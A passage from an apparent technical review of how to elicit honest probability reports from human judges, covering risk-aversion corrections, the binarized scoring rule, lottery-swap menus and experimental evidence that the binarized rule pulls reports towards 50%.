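Under the quadratic rule, a pessimistic judge reports exactly 50% for a range of beliefs. A report above 50% pays more if the claim is true, and a report below 50% pays more if it is false. A pessimist underweights the chance of the better payment in both cases, so reports on either side of 50% look unattractive. For example, if a pessimist gives a better payment with probability p the weight w(p) = p^1.2, a belief has to exceed about 56% before its weight exceeds one half. A judge with any belief from about 44% to 56% therefore reports exactly 50%, even with no other aversion to risk, and no later correction can recover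 which of these beliefs the judge held.

Experiments show such a cluster. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) gave 93 people known probabilities from 5% to 100%. Exactly 50% was the answer in 15.3% of the reports, although it should have been the answer in only 5%. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker later proposed adding a fixed sum to the payment for one of the outcomes, large enough that this outcome always pays more, whatever probability the person reports. This should remove the cluster, though they did not test it in an experiment.

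### Paying through the inverse of the utility function

A researcher who knows the judge's utility function can keep paying in money by adjusting the payments. The researcher takes any proper score and pays the amount of money whose utility to the judge equals that score. The judge's expected utility then equals the expected score, so honesty is again the best choice. Winkler suggested this in 1969, and Liu and Saona credit Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston with a general statement of it.

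For a judge with square-root utility, this means paying the square of the Brier score. On a $100 scale, a report of 75% earns $87.89 if the claim is true and $19.14 if it is false, while a report of 50% earns $56.25 either way. A judge who believes the probability is 75% values the honest report as much as a certain $66.02, and so prefers it to the safe report of 50%. For a judge with logarithmic utility, applying the inverse utility function to the logarithmic score gives a payment of r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, where r is the reported probability. This proportional scheme makes that judge report honestly, although it drives a risk-neutral judge to claim certainty.

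The example also shows that assuming the wrong utility function can badly distort reports. If the researcher pays squared Brier scores to a judge who is actually risk neutral, that judge should report 100% for any belief above two thirds. Even if the researcher assumes the right utility function, a judge who weights probabilities reports a decision weight, which the researcher has to convert back into a belief, as Carvalho does.

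Liu and Saona describe every rule that is proper for a judge with exponential utility and a known θ. They replace each payment s by e^(−θs). Since the judge's utility is minus this number, the judge wants the transformed payment to be as small as possible on average. The familiar picture then turns upside down: a rule is proper for this judge exactly when its transformed payments are the ends of tangent lines to a positive concave curve, with each tangent lying above the curve. In symbols, where the curve is smooth,

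s(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)],

with x equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If θ shrinks to zero and the payments settle down to a limit, that limit is a proper rule for a risk-neutral judge.

They chose exponential utility for practical as well as mathematical reasons. Adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change the judge's choices, so the researcher needs to know θ but not the judge's savings. The payment range still matters, because doubling all the payments has the same effect on reports as doubling θ.

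Any ordinary proper score h between 0 and 1 can be converted into such a rule by paying −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))h]. With θ = 1 and the Brier score on a $100 scale, a report of 75% pays $89.80 if the event happens and $32.37 if it doesn't, while a report of 50% pays $64.26 either way. The 50% report pays almost $11 less than under the original score, but an honest report of 75% pays only about $6 less on average. A risk-neutral judge who believes 75% would maximize their expected payment under this rule by reporting 87%.

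### Correcting the reports afterwards

The researcher can instead keep an ordinary proper rule, accept that it distorts reports, and infer the belief behind each report. Offerman and colleagues do this separately for every person. Each person first reports under the quadratic rule on events with known probabilities. If someone reports 69% when the known probability is 75%, the researcher later reads that person's report of 69% on an uncertain claim as a belief of 75%. With enough such points, the researcher can build a correction curve for that person without knowing whether curved utility or probability weighting caused the distortion.

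Offerman and colleagues used their curves to correct reports about the performance of stocks. The probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens should equal the sum of their separate probabilities, a property called additivity. The corrections reduced violations of additivity but did not eliminate them. The remaining violations therefore came either from the beliefs themselves or from distortions that do not appear when people report known probabilities.

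In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010), Andersen, Fountain and colleagues estimated risk attitudes from a separate task. They recruited 140 students in the week before the 2008 US presidential election and asked, among other things, who would win and by how much. About half reported under the quadratic rule and half under the linear rule (the proportional scheme). The maximum payment was $100, and a slider displayed both possible payments for every report. The students also made 45 choices between lotteries with stated probabilities and prizes of up to $100. The researchers fitted one statistical model to both tasks, so that the lottery choices determined the utility function and the reports then determined the beliefs.

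The lotteries showed mild risk aversion even at very small stakes, contrary to the idea that people treat small payments as a trivial addition to their wealth. Relative risk aversion rose from 0.3 near $0 to 0.49 at $25 and 0.81 at $100. For comparison, it is 0.5 for square-root utility.

| Event | Average report | Corrected for utility | Corrected for utility and probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
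| Obama wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

As the odds formula predicts, the corrections move every average away from 50%. For a report of 71%, the fitted utility function gives a ratio of marginal utilities of about 0.65. Dividing the report's odds by 0.65 gives a belief of 79%, close to the model's 80%. Andersen and colleagues argue that the raw 71% is implausibly low because prediction market prices implied that Obama had about an 85% chance.

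But the two corrections differ by 13 points for the same reports, and 85% lies between them. The model with probability weighting fit the lottery choices better, but that does not prove that it recovers beliefs better. Its estimated weighting was optimistic, which by itself would push reports away from 50%, so the larger correction presumably comes from the more strongly curved utility function that the model needed to compensate. A researcher using a different but equally respectable model of risk could get another answer.

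Results under the linear rule raise a more basic doubt about correcting reports for risk aversion. Someone with the fitted utility function who believed Obama had an 80% chance should have reported about 72% under the quadratic rule and about 93% under the linear one. The average reports were 69% and 74% respectively. For the other two election events, the averages under the two rules differed by only one point. Andersen and colleagues see this similarity as supporting the linear rule, which is easier to explain. It could also mean that many students reported roughly what they believed without working out the best report. If so, correcting for risk aversion moves honest reports away from what the students believed.

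Both methods also assume that people treat a personal belief of 75% as they treat a stated chance of 75%. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike uncertain events more than known risks, and neither method adjusts for this. Uncertainty in the estimates of risk attitudes also makes the estimates of belief less precise. For one of the election questions, the standard error of the estimated belief was 0.054 when the researchers treated risk attitudes as known exactly, and 0.079 when they did not.

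The method of Offerman and colleagues can correct an individual judge's reports for risk attitude, but each judge must first complete a long series of calibration tasks. The method of Andersen and colleagues can use risk estimates from other people in the same population, so it takes less work but is better suited to averages than to one judge's verdict on one debate. Under both methods, honest reporting is not the best choice for risk-averse judges, so a researcher can't truthfully tell them it is. Andersen and colleagues told their students that the right choice depended partly on how much they liked to gamble.

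### One payment rule for everyone

Liu and Saona prove that when payments depend only on the report and the outcome, it is nearly impossible to find a rule that makes honesty the best choice whatever the judge's attitude to risk. This holds even if all judges have exponential utility and differ only in θ.

The proof begins with extremely risk-averse judges, who care only about the worse of the two payments. If one report between 0% and 100% guaranteed a higher minimum than another, these judges would choose it whatever they believed, so all such reports must have the same minimum. If two reports both pay this minimum when the claim is false, they must also pay the same amount when it is true, because otherwise everyone would prefer the one that paid more. The same reasoning applies to reports that pay the minimum when the claim is true. At most two pairs of payments remain, and the switch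 between them has to come at 50%.

The rule must therefore either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome the judge called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. (Reports of exactly 0% or 100% can carry an extra penalty for being wrong.) The second option is the fixed bonus for the right answer, which reveals only which answer the judge favours.

Even if nobody is infinitely risk averse, the odds formula suggests that excluding the extreme cases wouldn't help much. Wherever the two payments differ, judges with different θ have different ratios of marginal utilities, so payments that vary smoothly with the report cannot make an exactly honest report the best choice for judges with even two different values of θ.

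In 2011, Lambert found a similar limit for a much broader class of people. He assumed only that they judge a gamble by the probabilities they attach to its payments, without requiring expected utility. As Liu and Saona summarise his result, fixed payments for each outcome can generally reveal only whether a person thinks an event is more likely than not. Liu and Saona's theorem shows that even assuming exponential utility is not enough to learn more if θ can take any value. Lambert also showed that the limit can be avoided by letting the report affect the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money.

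Approximate honesty is easier to achieve. If judges have exponential utility and their risk aversion has a known upper limit, a small enough Brier payment keeps every report close to the judge's belief. Suppose no judge has a θ above 0.02 per dollar, twice the value used to compare the Brier and logarithmic rules. With a maximum payment of $5, the report's odds differ from the belief's by at most about 10%, and a judge who believes 75% reports at least 74%. The drawback is that misreporting by ten points lowers a risk-neutral judge's expected payment by only five cents.

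### The rule that best motivates research

The fixed bonus has one advantage over the Brier rule. It can give a judge a stronger incentive to look for evidence. Liu and Saona study an agent who can observe one piece of evidence, at a cost, before reporting. The payer knows how informative the evidence could be and how risk averse the agent is, but not what the evidence costs the agent. Every payment must lie between $0 and $1. The best rule is the one that makes the agent willing to bear the highest cost.

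They prove that a rule with only two pairs of payments achieves the maximum. One pair applies to all reports below the prior, the agent's belief before seeing the evidence, and the other to all reports above it. If the prior is 50%, the rule is the fixed bonus, which pays $1 for favouring the right answer and nothing otherwise. If the prior is 20% and the agent is risk neutral, a report below 20% can pay $1 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true, while a report above 20% pays $1 if it is true and $0.75 if it is false. For an agent with θ = 1, the $0.75 becomes $0.64. The payments depend on the prior and θ, but not on how informative the evidence is.

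In Liu and Saona's example, an agent starts at 50% and the evidence will move them to 75% or 25%. Under the fixed bonus, the evidence raises the chance of winning $1 from one half to three quarters, so a risk-neutral agent would pay up to $0.25 for it. Under the Brier rule with the same maximum, the evidence raises the expected payment only from $0.75 to $0.8125, so the agent would pay up to about $0.06. Risk aversion, measured by θ, can strengthen or weaken the incentive to get the evidence. Under the fixed bonus, the most the agent would pay rises to about $0.26 at θ = 0.69 but approaches zero as θ grows very large.

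Unlike this model, a debate presents evidence in stages. Suppose a judge with a fixed bonus is 70% sure halfway through. The judge has no financial reason to keep reading unless the rest could take them below 50%, even if it could establish whether 70% should be 55% or 95%. The bonus also gives the judge no reason to report the final probability exactly.

Liu and Saona leave strictly proper rules for this problem to future work. For a risk-neutral judge, a mixture partly combines the two aims. If nine tenths of the payment follows the fixed bonus and one tenth follows the Brier rule, the evidence in the example is worth $0.23, and only the honest report gives the highest expected payment. A ten-point misreport on the same side of 50% lowers the expected payment by a tenth of a cent.

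## How does paying in chances of a prize remove the effect of risk attitudes?

When a scoring rule pays in money, the judge's best report depends on both their belief and their utility function. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) explains that this is difficult because the researcher knows neither and can make the payment depend on only one outcome.

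Paying in chances makes the utility function irrelevant. The judge ends up with one of only two amounts, say $8 or nothing, and the report affects only the chance of getting the $8. If that chance is w, the judge's expected utility is

w·u(8) + (1 − w)·u(0) = u(0) + w·[u(8) − u(0)].

The bracket is positive for anyone who would rather have $8 than nothing, so expected utility rises in a straight line with w. The shape of the utility function between $0 and $8 doesn't matter, because no payment falls between them. A risk-neutral judge values an 84% chance of $8 at $6.72 and a judge with square-root utility values it at $5.64, but both prefer it to an 83% chance of $8.

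### From lottery tickets to the binarized rule

Schlag and van der Weele trace the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Cedric Smith, who proposed paying people in lottery tickets. Smith wrote that he had adapted the idea from Savage's 1954 book, but Savage later credited Smith.

Experimenters first paid people in chances of a prize to study bargaining. Theories of bargaining based their predictions on the players' utilities, which nobody could observe. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) therefore had pairs of players bargain over lottery tickets. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains that an experimenter can set the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. A player's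 expected utility then equals their share of the tickets, whatever the size of the prize.

Economists then applied the method to beliefs. Franklin Allen published a version for yes-or-no claims in 1987, and McKelvey and Page used a randomized quadratic rule in a 1990 experiment. Hossain and Okui (2009) extended the method to almost any quantity that a scoring rule can elicit from a risk-neutral person. Their paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave the method the name most economists now use, and was published in 2013 as *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. Schlag and van der Weele had independently worked out much the same method.

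### The binarized scoring rule

For a yes-or-no claim, the procedure has five steps.

1. The judge reports a probability r that the claim is true.
2. The researcher finds out whether the claim is true.
3. The researcher computes the judge's loss, which is (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false.
4. The researcher draws a random number K that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the report or the outcome.
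5. The judge wins the prize if the loss is smaller than K, and otherwise gets nothing.

The random number K exceeds a loss of L with probability 1 − L, so the judge wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. These probabilities equal the Brier payments in dollars. If the judge's belief is p, the overall chance of winning is therefore the expected Brier payment, 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest when r = p. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize does best to report honestly.

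*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) uses the rule with a prize of $8. A judge who believes that a claim is 80% likely has the following chances of winning the prize.

| Report | Chance of $8 if the claim is true | Chance of $8 if it is false | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
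| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Lowering the report from 80% to 70% reduces the judge's chance of winning the prize by 5 percentage points if the claim is true and raises it by 15 points if the claim is false. But the judge thinks the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. Weighted by the judge's probabilities, the loss is 4 points and the gain is 3, so the overall chance of winning falls by one point, which is worth eight cents to a risk-neutral judge.

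If the researcher paid the Brier score in money, with the same $8 maximum, an honest report of 80% would earn $7.68 if the event happened and $2.88 if it didn't. A judge with square-root utility who believed the probability was 80% would report about 74%. Under the binarized rule, the same judge should report 80%, and the researcher can truthfully say that an honest report gives the best chance of winning.

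The binarized rule also works for many judges who do not maximise expected utility. A pessimist, who reports exactly 50% for a range of beliefs when the Brier rule pays in money, still gives more weight to a higher chance of the prize. Honesty is therefore their best choice under the binarized rule, provided they work out their overall chance of winning. Hossain and Okui prove that the rule works for anyone who prefers better odds of the larger prize. They also cover prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 model of choice, in which people give each outcome its own decision weight. For people who choose this way, they advise against a consolation prize, because the weight on it could make a lower chance of the main prize look attractive.

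Squared losses are hard to explain to people who don't use algebra. Wilson and Vespa, in *Paired-Uniform Scoring* (2016), found an equivalent procedure that needs no formula. A computer draws two numbers between 0 and 100. If the claim is true, the judge wins the prize when the report is above at least one of them. If the claim is false, the judge wins when the report is below at least one. A judge who reports 80% on a true claim loses only if both draws are above 80, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the chance of winning is 96%. If the claim is false, the same judge loses if both draws are below 80, which leaves a 36% chance of winning. In the field, a researcher can replace the computer with two ten-sided dice if judges pick from eleven ranges, such as 75–85%, instead of giving an exact number.

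### Paying other scores in chances

A researcher can binarize any bounded proper scoring rule, not only the Brier rule. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs by Paying in Chance*, do this by rescaling the score to lie between 0 and 1 and using the result as the chance of winning the prize. The rescaling must be linear, because a nonlinear one can change which report is best.

The logarithmic rule's scores have no lower bound, so the researcher has to limit the reports, for example to between 1% and 99%, before converting the scores into chances of a prize. Capping the losses instead would again give judges who are nearly certain a reason to report 100%.

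Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives a reason to prefer the Brier version. Let G(p) be an honest judge's overall chance of winning at belief p. For any binarized proper rule, the slope of G equals the chance of winning if the claim is true minus the chance if it is false. Since both are probabilities, the slope is between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The faster it rises at a given belief, the more a small misreport there lowers the judge's chance of winning. Under the Brier rule, the slope rises by the full 2 at a constant rate, so any other rule has a weaker incentive at some beliefs. The Brier version therefore gives the strongest guaranteed incentive when a researcher doesn't know what judges will believe, although a different rule could do better for beliefs in a known range.

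### Swapping a bet for a lottery

The main alternative to the binarized rule lets the judge state how high a lottery's known odds must be before they prefer it to a bet on the claim. The method adapts a 1964 procedure by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak for measuring how much someone values an object. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, credits David Grether with first proposing it for beliefs in 1981 and Edi Karni with studying it formally in 2009, though he finds the underlying logic in Savage's 1954 book.

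1. The judge reports a probability r.
2. The researcher draws a random number k that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. If k is below r, the judge keeps a bet that pays the prize if the claim is true.
4. If k is r or higher, the judge swaps the bet for a lottery that pays the same prize with probability k.

For each draw k, the lottery wins with probability k, and the judge believes the bet wins with probability p. The judge therefore prefers the bet when k is below p and the lottery when k is above p. Reporting r = p gives the judge the bet in the first case and the lottery in the second. Any other report gives the judge the worse option for some draws and never a better one.

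Take the judge who believes 80% but reports 70%. The misreport makes a difference only if k falls between 70% and 80%, which happens one time in ten. The judge then gets a lottery that wins 75% of the time on average, when the bet would have won 80% of the time. The expected cost is 5 points one time in ten, or half a percentage point. Over all draws, the chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = ½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2,

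which is 82% for an honest report of 80%, 81.5% for a report of 70% and 80% for a report of 60%. Each misreport costs exactly half as much as it does under the binarized rule with the same prize.

The lottery swap also gives a judge a better chance of the prize when the claim looks true than when it looks false. A judge who is certain that the claim is true expects to win every time, while one who is certain that it is false expects to win only half the time. Under the binarized rule, both expect to win every time. In a debate between answers A and B, a researcher using the swap would have to choose which answer the bet is on, and a judge could win more often when that answer looked right. Choosing the answer by a coin toss before each debate would remove this advantage on average, without changing which report is best for the judge.

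A researcher can present the swap as a list of choices instead of a random threshold. Every row offers the same $8 prize.

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the claim is true | 1% chance of $8 |
| 2 | $8 if the claim is true | 2% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 80 | $8 if the claim is true | 80% chance of $8 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the claim is true | 100% chance of $8 |

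The judge chooses an option in each row, or names the row at which they would switch from A to B. The researcher then picks one row at random and pays the option the judge chose there. Healy tells participants that if they lie about their switching point, they might end up with an option they like less. The researcher can also draw rows near the judges' likely beliefs more often, which strengthens the incentive there but makes the procedure harder to explain.

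In *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, Holt and Smith (2016) split the list into two stages, which lets them locate the precise point of indifference. They consider the menu more transparent and intuitive than the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

### When the assumptions fail

Both procedures need judges who always prefer a higher chance of the prize. The extremely risk-averse judges in Liu and Saona's proof care only about the worst possible payment. Under the binarized rule, if such a judge thinks the claim could be either true or false, every report could pay them nothing, so they have no reason to choose one over another. More realistically, a judge might not distinguish between similar chances. If an 80% chance and an 84% chance both feel like "probably", a judge who believes the claim is 80% likely sees no difference between any two reports from 60% to 100%,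 because they all give between an 80% and an 84% chance of winning.

The binarized rule also assumes that judges can reduce a two-stage lottery to one overall chance. In the first stage the claim turns out true or false, and in the second a random draw decides whether the judge wins. The 84% in the example comes from weighting 96% by 0.8 and 36% by 0.2. A judge who compares the two columns of the table without weighting them would see moving from 80% to 70% as an improvement, because it loses 5 points in one column and gains 15 in the other. Moving on to 60% loses 7 and gains 13, and moving to 50% loses 9 and gains 11. This judge stops at 50%, despite believing the chance is 80% and having no aversion to risk.

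The choice list avoids this mistake because no row has two columns of chances to combine. The judge only decides whether the claim is more or less likely than a stated percentage. Healy proves that the binarized Brier rule elicits the truth under every rescaling of its chances only if the judge reduces the two stages to a single overall chance. The list needs only the weaker assumption that the judge never chooses a set of answers that gives a less preferred option in some rows and a better one in none. This is a good theoretical argument for the list, although a judge who treats the whole list as one gamble could still answer individual rows untruthfully.

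The list is less robust when judges dislike uncertain odds. Healy defines a belief of 80% as being indifferent between a bet on the claim and a known 80% chance of the same prize, but a judge may think a claim is 80% likely and still prefer a known 70% chance to the bet. Suppose a judge values a known chance by its square root, and then averages over whether the claim is true. They value the bet at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as a lottery with a 64% chance (√0.64 = 0.8), so they switch at 64%. Under the binarized rule they report about 74%, because they treat chances as the earlier square-root judge treated money. The researcher could detect the problem by running the list separately for the claim and its opposite. This judge would switch at 4% for the opposite claim, so the two reports would add up to 68% instead of 100%.

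Mistrust of the random draw does not always distort reports. If the judge suspects that the researcher withholds one prize in ten, whatever the report or outcome, every chance shrinks by a tenth and the honest report remains best. But if the judge trusts the bet and suspects only the lotteries, the swap produces too high a report. The judge treats a stated 80% chance as 72%, so a judge who believes 80% keeps the bet until the stated chance reaches about 89%, and reports 89%. The binarized rule is vulnerable to other suspicions. For example, a judge who thinks that only chances above 90% are genuine would do best by reporting 100%. Healy recommends a physical randomizing device for the lotteries, and the dice version of the binarized rule gives judges the same reassurance.

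The prize must also be worth the same to the judge whether the claim is true or false. If the judge has also bet $100 on the claim with a friend, the $8 prize may matter more to them if the claim is false, because they will have lost the $100. This gives them a reason to report a lower probability than they believe. A second prize on a related debate can have a similar effect. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can overcome it without complete knowledge of the judge's utility function. Finally, the researcher has to establish the true answer and be able to show it to the judge. Healy knows of no strictly incentive-compatible way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify, and he suspects none exists.

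## Do people report truthfully when paid by a binarized scoring rule?

Under the binarized rule, a judge who always prefers a better chance of the prize does best by reporting their true belief. Researchers can't easily check whether real people do this, because they can't see what a person believes. Experimenters therefore give participants the belief. For example, they say there is an 80% chance that a hidden urn is red, then ask how likely it is to be red. Anyone who understands the question and wants the prize should answer 80%.

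Danz and colleagues call every answer that differs from the stated probability a false report, though the person may have honestly misread the question or doubted the stated odds. To find out how many false reports the payments cause, they gave several groups the same questions and the same prize but told them different amounts about how their answers affected their chances of winning.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson argue that a payment rule needs to be behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that real people who see the incentives move towards the truthful report. They propose two minimum conditions. Telling people more about the payments should make their reports more truthful, and when people choose directly among the payments, without being asked about their beliefs, most should pick the option that is best in theory. They note that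 auctions, matching algorithms and voting systems need the same kind of testing because these also depend on people revealing private information.

### Early comparisons with the quadratic rule

Doubts about paying people in chances to win a prize predate the name "binarized scoring rule". In 1999, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had people choose between gambles and put values on them, paying one group in money and another in tickets for a prize. In theory, the ticket group should have cared only about the average number of tickets. But it departed further from maximizing average tickets than the money group did from maximizing average money. The difference grew when participants could easily look up each gamble's average payoff. These results raise doubts about the method, although the experiment didn't test reports of beliefs.

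The first tests on beliefs were more favourable. Hossain and Okui had each participant report known probabilities under both the quadratic (Brier) rule and the binarized rule, and the reports were closer to the truth under the binarized rule. Because experience with one rule can affect how people treat the other, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave the rules to separate groups, and the binarized rule kept its advantage. Danz and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Harrison and Phillips as favourable to the binarized rule.

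These comparisons made the binarized rule the standard choice in experimental economics, but they only ranked it against a rule that already distorted reports and did not establish that most people told the truth under it. Some later users had doubts about the rule. In a 2017 study by Babcock and colleagues, reported beliefs changed in the same direction as behaviour but looked too cautious.

### The two-urn experiment

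Danz and colleagues recruited undergraduates in Pittsburgh, about 60 for each main version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, participants learned the chance that the selected urn was red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and used a slider to report how likely it was to be red. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn and reported again after each one. The experimenters paid for one of the three answers in each of two rounds, with an $8 prize at stake each time.

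In the Information version, the instructions said that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning and described in words how the rule worked. The screen showed the chance of winning under each colour for whatever report the participant was considering. After each round, participants saw the chance they had earned.

Even so, 41.5% of the reports of a known probability were false, and 85% of participants made at least one false report. The false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they did not become less common over the ten rounds. About a quarter of reports were false when the known probability was 50%, and more than half were false at the other probabilities.

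These figures come from the article published in 2022. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported an error rate "in excess of 40 percent" and found that 15% of participants were consistently truthful, which matches the published results. Its summary attributed the errors to a biased perception of the incentives, whereas the published article divides them among several possible causes.

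Here are the published rates for all the versions that asked for a probability. The last two columns give the direction of the false reports when the known probability was not 50%. The few false reports not in those columns were on the wrong side of 50%.

| Version | False reports at 50% | False reports at 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | Of all these reports, moved towards 50% | Moved towards the nearer extreme |
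|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Information plus calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No Information | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

The No Information group faced the same payments. Its members knew that $8 was at stake and that honesty gave them the best chance of winning it, but they never saw the chances or a description of the rule. They made far fewer false reports, and half reported the known probability every time, compared with 15% in the Information group. The binarized rule therefore fails the first condition, because people who knew more about the incentives reported less truthfully.

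The pull to centre is the tendency to report a probability nearer to 50% than one's belief. Within the Information group alone, more false reports moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme, but the difference was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058). The comparison between groups gives much stronger evidence. Showing people the payments raised the share of reports that moved towards 50% from 5.8% to 28.3%, while the increase in reports that moved towards the nearer extreme could easily be due to chance.

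Reports were also pulled more strongly toward 50% when the known probability was further from it. Danz and colleagues fitted a model in which each report is a weighted average of the known probability and 50%. The weight on 50% was about 0.15 when the known probability was 30% or 70%, and about 0.29 when it was 20% or 80%. With a weight of 0.29, a judge who believes the probability is 80% would report about 71%. If a trainer rewarded debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's reported probabilities, that change would shrink the gap between their rewards from 2.0 to 1.3.

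### What draws people towards 50%?

Misunderstanding the question cannot be the main cause of the false reports. The No Information group answered the same question, and only 20.3% of its reports were false when the known probability was not 50%. If the Information group made ordinary errors at the same rate, those errors would account for about 38% of its false reports. The rest are related to what people learned about the payments.

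A second possibility is that people can't combine the two stages of the lottery into one overall chance. The calculator version tested this by letting participants enter their belief and see the overall chance of winning for every possible report. The share of false reports at the off-centre probabilities fell from 52.8% to 39.8%, and false reports no longer moved towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme.

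Danz and colleagues infer that trouble with two-stage lotteries explains roughly a quarter of the false reports in the Information group. The true share could be larger, because a calculator helps only those who use it well. Among participants who had the calculator, those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports, but scores made no difference in the Information and No Information groups. The calculator did not undo the whole effect of showing the payments, since reports that moved towards 50% were still almost three times as common with it as in the No Information group.

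Some people may like to even out their chances of winning across the two outcomes. The temptation grows as their belief gets closer to certainty. If a judge believes 99% and reports 89%, their chance of winning falls from 99.99% to 98.79% if the claim is true and rises from about 2% to 21% if it is false. That trade can look attractive, though it lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point.

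Several participants described this kind of reasoning in a survey after the experiment. One kept starting at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". Another said they were averse to risk. But ordinary risk aversion over money should not matter here, since there are only two possible payments. Participants' choices in a separate set of gambles also did not predict who reported falsely or who moved towards 50%. Participants would have to prefer even chances for their own sake, which is outside standard expected utility theory. Such a preference could explain many of the false reports that remained when participants had the calculator, but the experiment did not measure it directly.

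People may also misreport because doing so barely lowers their chance of winning. A ten-point error lowers the overall chance by just one percentage point, whatever the belief. Weak incentives alone would make people careless in both directions, so they can't explain why reports lean toward the centre. But when the incentive to be honest is this weak, even a mild preference for even chances or a slight misunderstanding is enough to outweigh it. The calculator also made it easier to see how small the loss was, which may be why its users still made many false reports, but about equally in both directions. The prize was $8 in every version, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger prize would reduce the problem.

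To test the second condition, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. In this Incentives-Only version, 162 people made two choices, each time picking one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, whose chances of winning $8 were the same as those the binarized rule gives for reports of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one choice and 30% in the other.

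When the probability was 20%, 51% of participants chose a pair with more even chances than the best one and 20% chose a more extreme pair, so fewer than a third chose the best pair. At 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%. Nobody in this version could have misunderstood a question about beliefs or objected to repeating a number they had just read, so the payments themselves must attract people to more even chances. The result doesn't show whether participants liked even chances or had trouble with two-stage lotteries, because they had no calculator. They also had no advice about which pair was best, which makes this a harder test than the usual belief question.

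### Learning the payments by experience

The Feedback group began with the same instructions as the No Information group, but after each round participants saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned, given the urn's actual colour. In the first two rounds, 21.7% of their reports of known probabilities were false, the same as the No Information group's average. The rate rose to the Information group's level within about four rounds and was 34.2% in the last two rounds.

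Most of the false reports added in later rounds were exaggerations, although Danz and colleagues describe the increase as a growing centre bias. Between the first two rounds and the last two, the share of off-centre reports that moved towards the nearer extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while the share that moved towards 50% rose from 3.1% to 8.7%. This may be because the more likely colour comes up more often, and when it does, a more extreme report gives a better chance of winning. People who learn the rule from experience may therefore reach a different conclusion than people who study a display of both outcomes. The figures cover only four rounds, so the direction of the false reports is less certain than their overall increase.

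A debate judge who sees a payment after every debate is in a similar position to the Feedback group. Even without reading the payment formula, the judge could learn enough from a few dozen payments to start adjusting their reports.

### Beliefs that people must form for themselves

Debate judges have to work out a probability from evidence rather than start with a known one. Participants in this experiment did this only after the balls were drawn. The correct answer then follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Few people can apply it exactly, so Danz and colleagues counted reports more than 15 points from the correct answer. These made up 33% of reports in the Information group and 25–28% in the other groups, except towards the end of the Feedback version.

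The difference was clearest for reports of exactly 50%. When the correct answer was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, participants who saw the payments answered 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who had no information about them. The payments therefore distort reports of beliefs that people have formed from evidence, as well as reports of numbers they have just read. The effect on accuracy is smaller, though, because people also make large errors in forming their beliefs.

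### How shaded reports changed a finding about gender

Danz and colleagues then asked whether the distortion was large enough to change a study's conclusion. In a 2007 experiment, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had found that men choose to compete more often than women who perform equally well, and that men's greater confidence explains part of the gap. Danz and colleagues ran a new version online with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants added two-digit numbers, first for $0.50 per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid only the winner, at $2.00 per correct answer. They then chose one of the two payment schemes for a further round.

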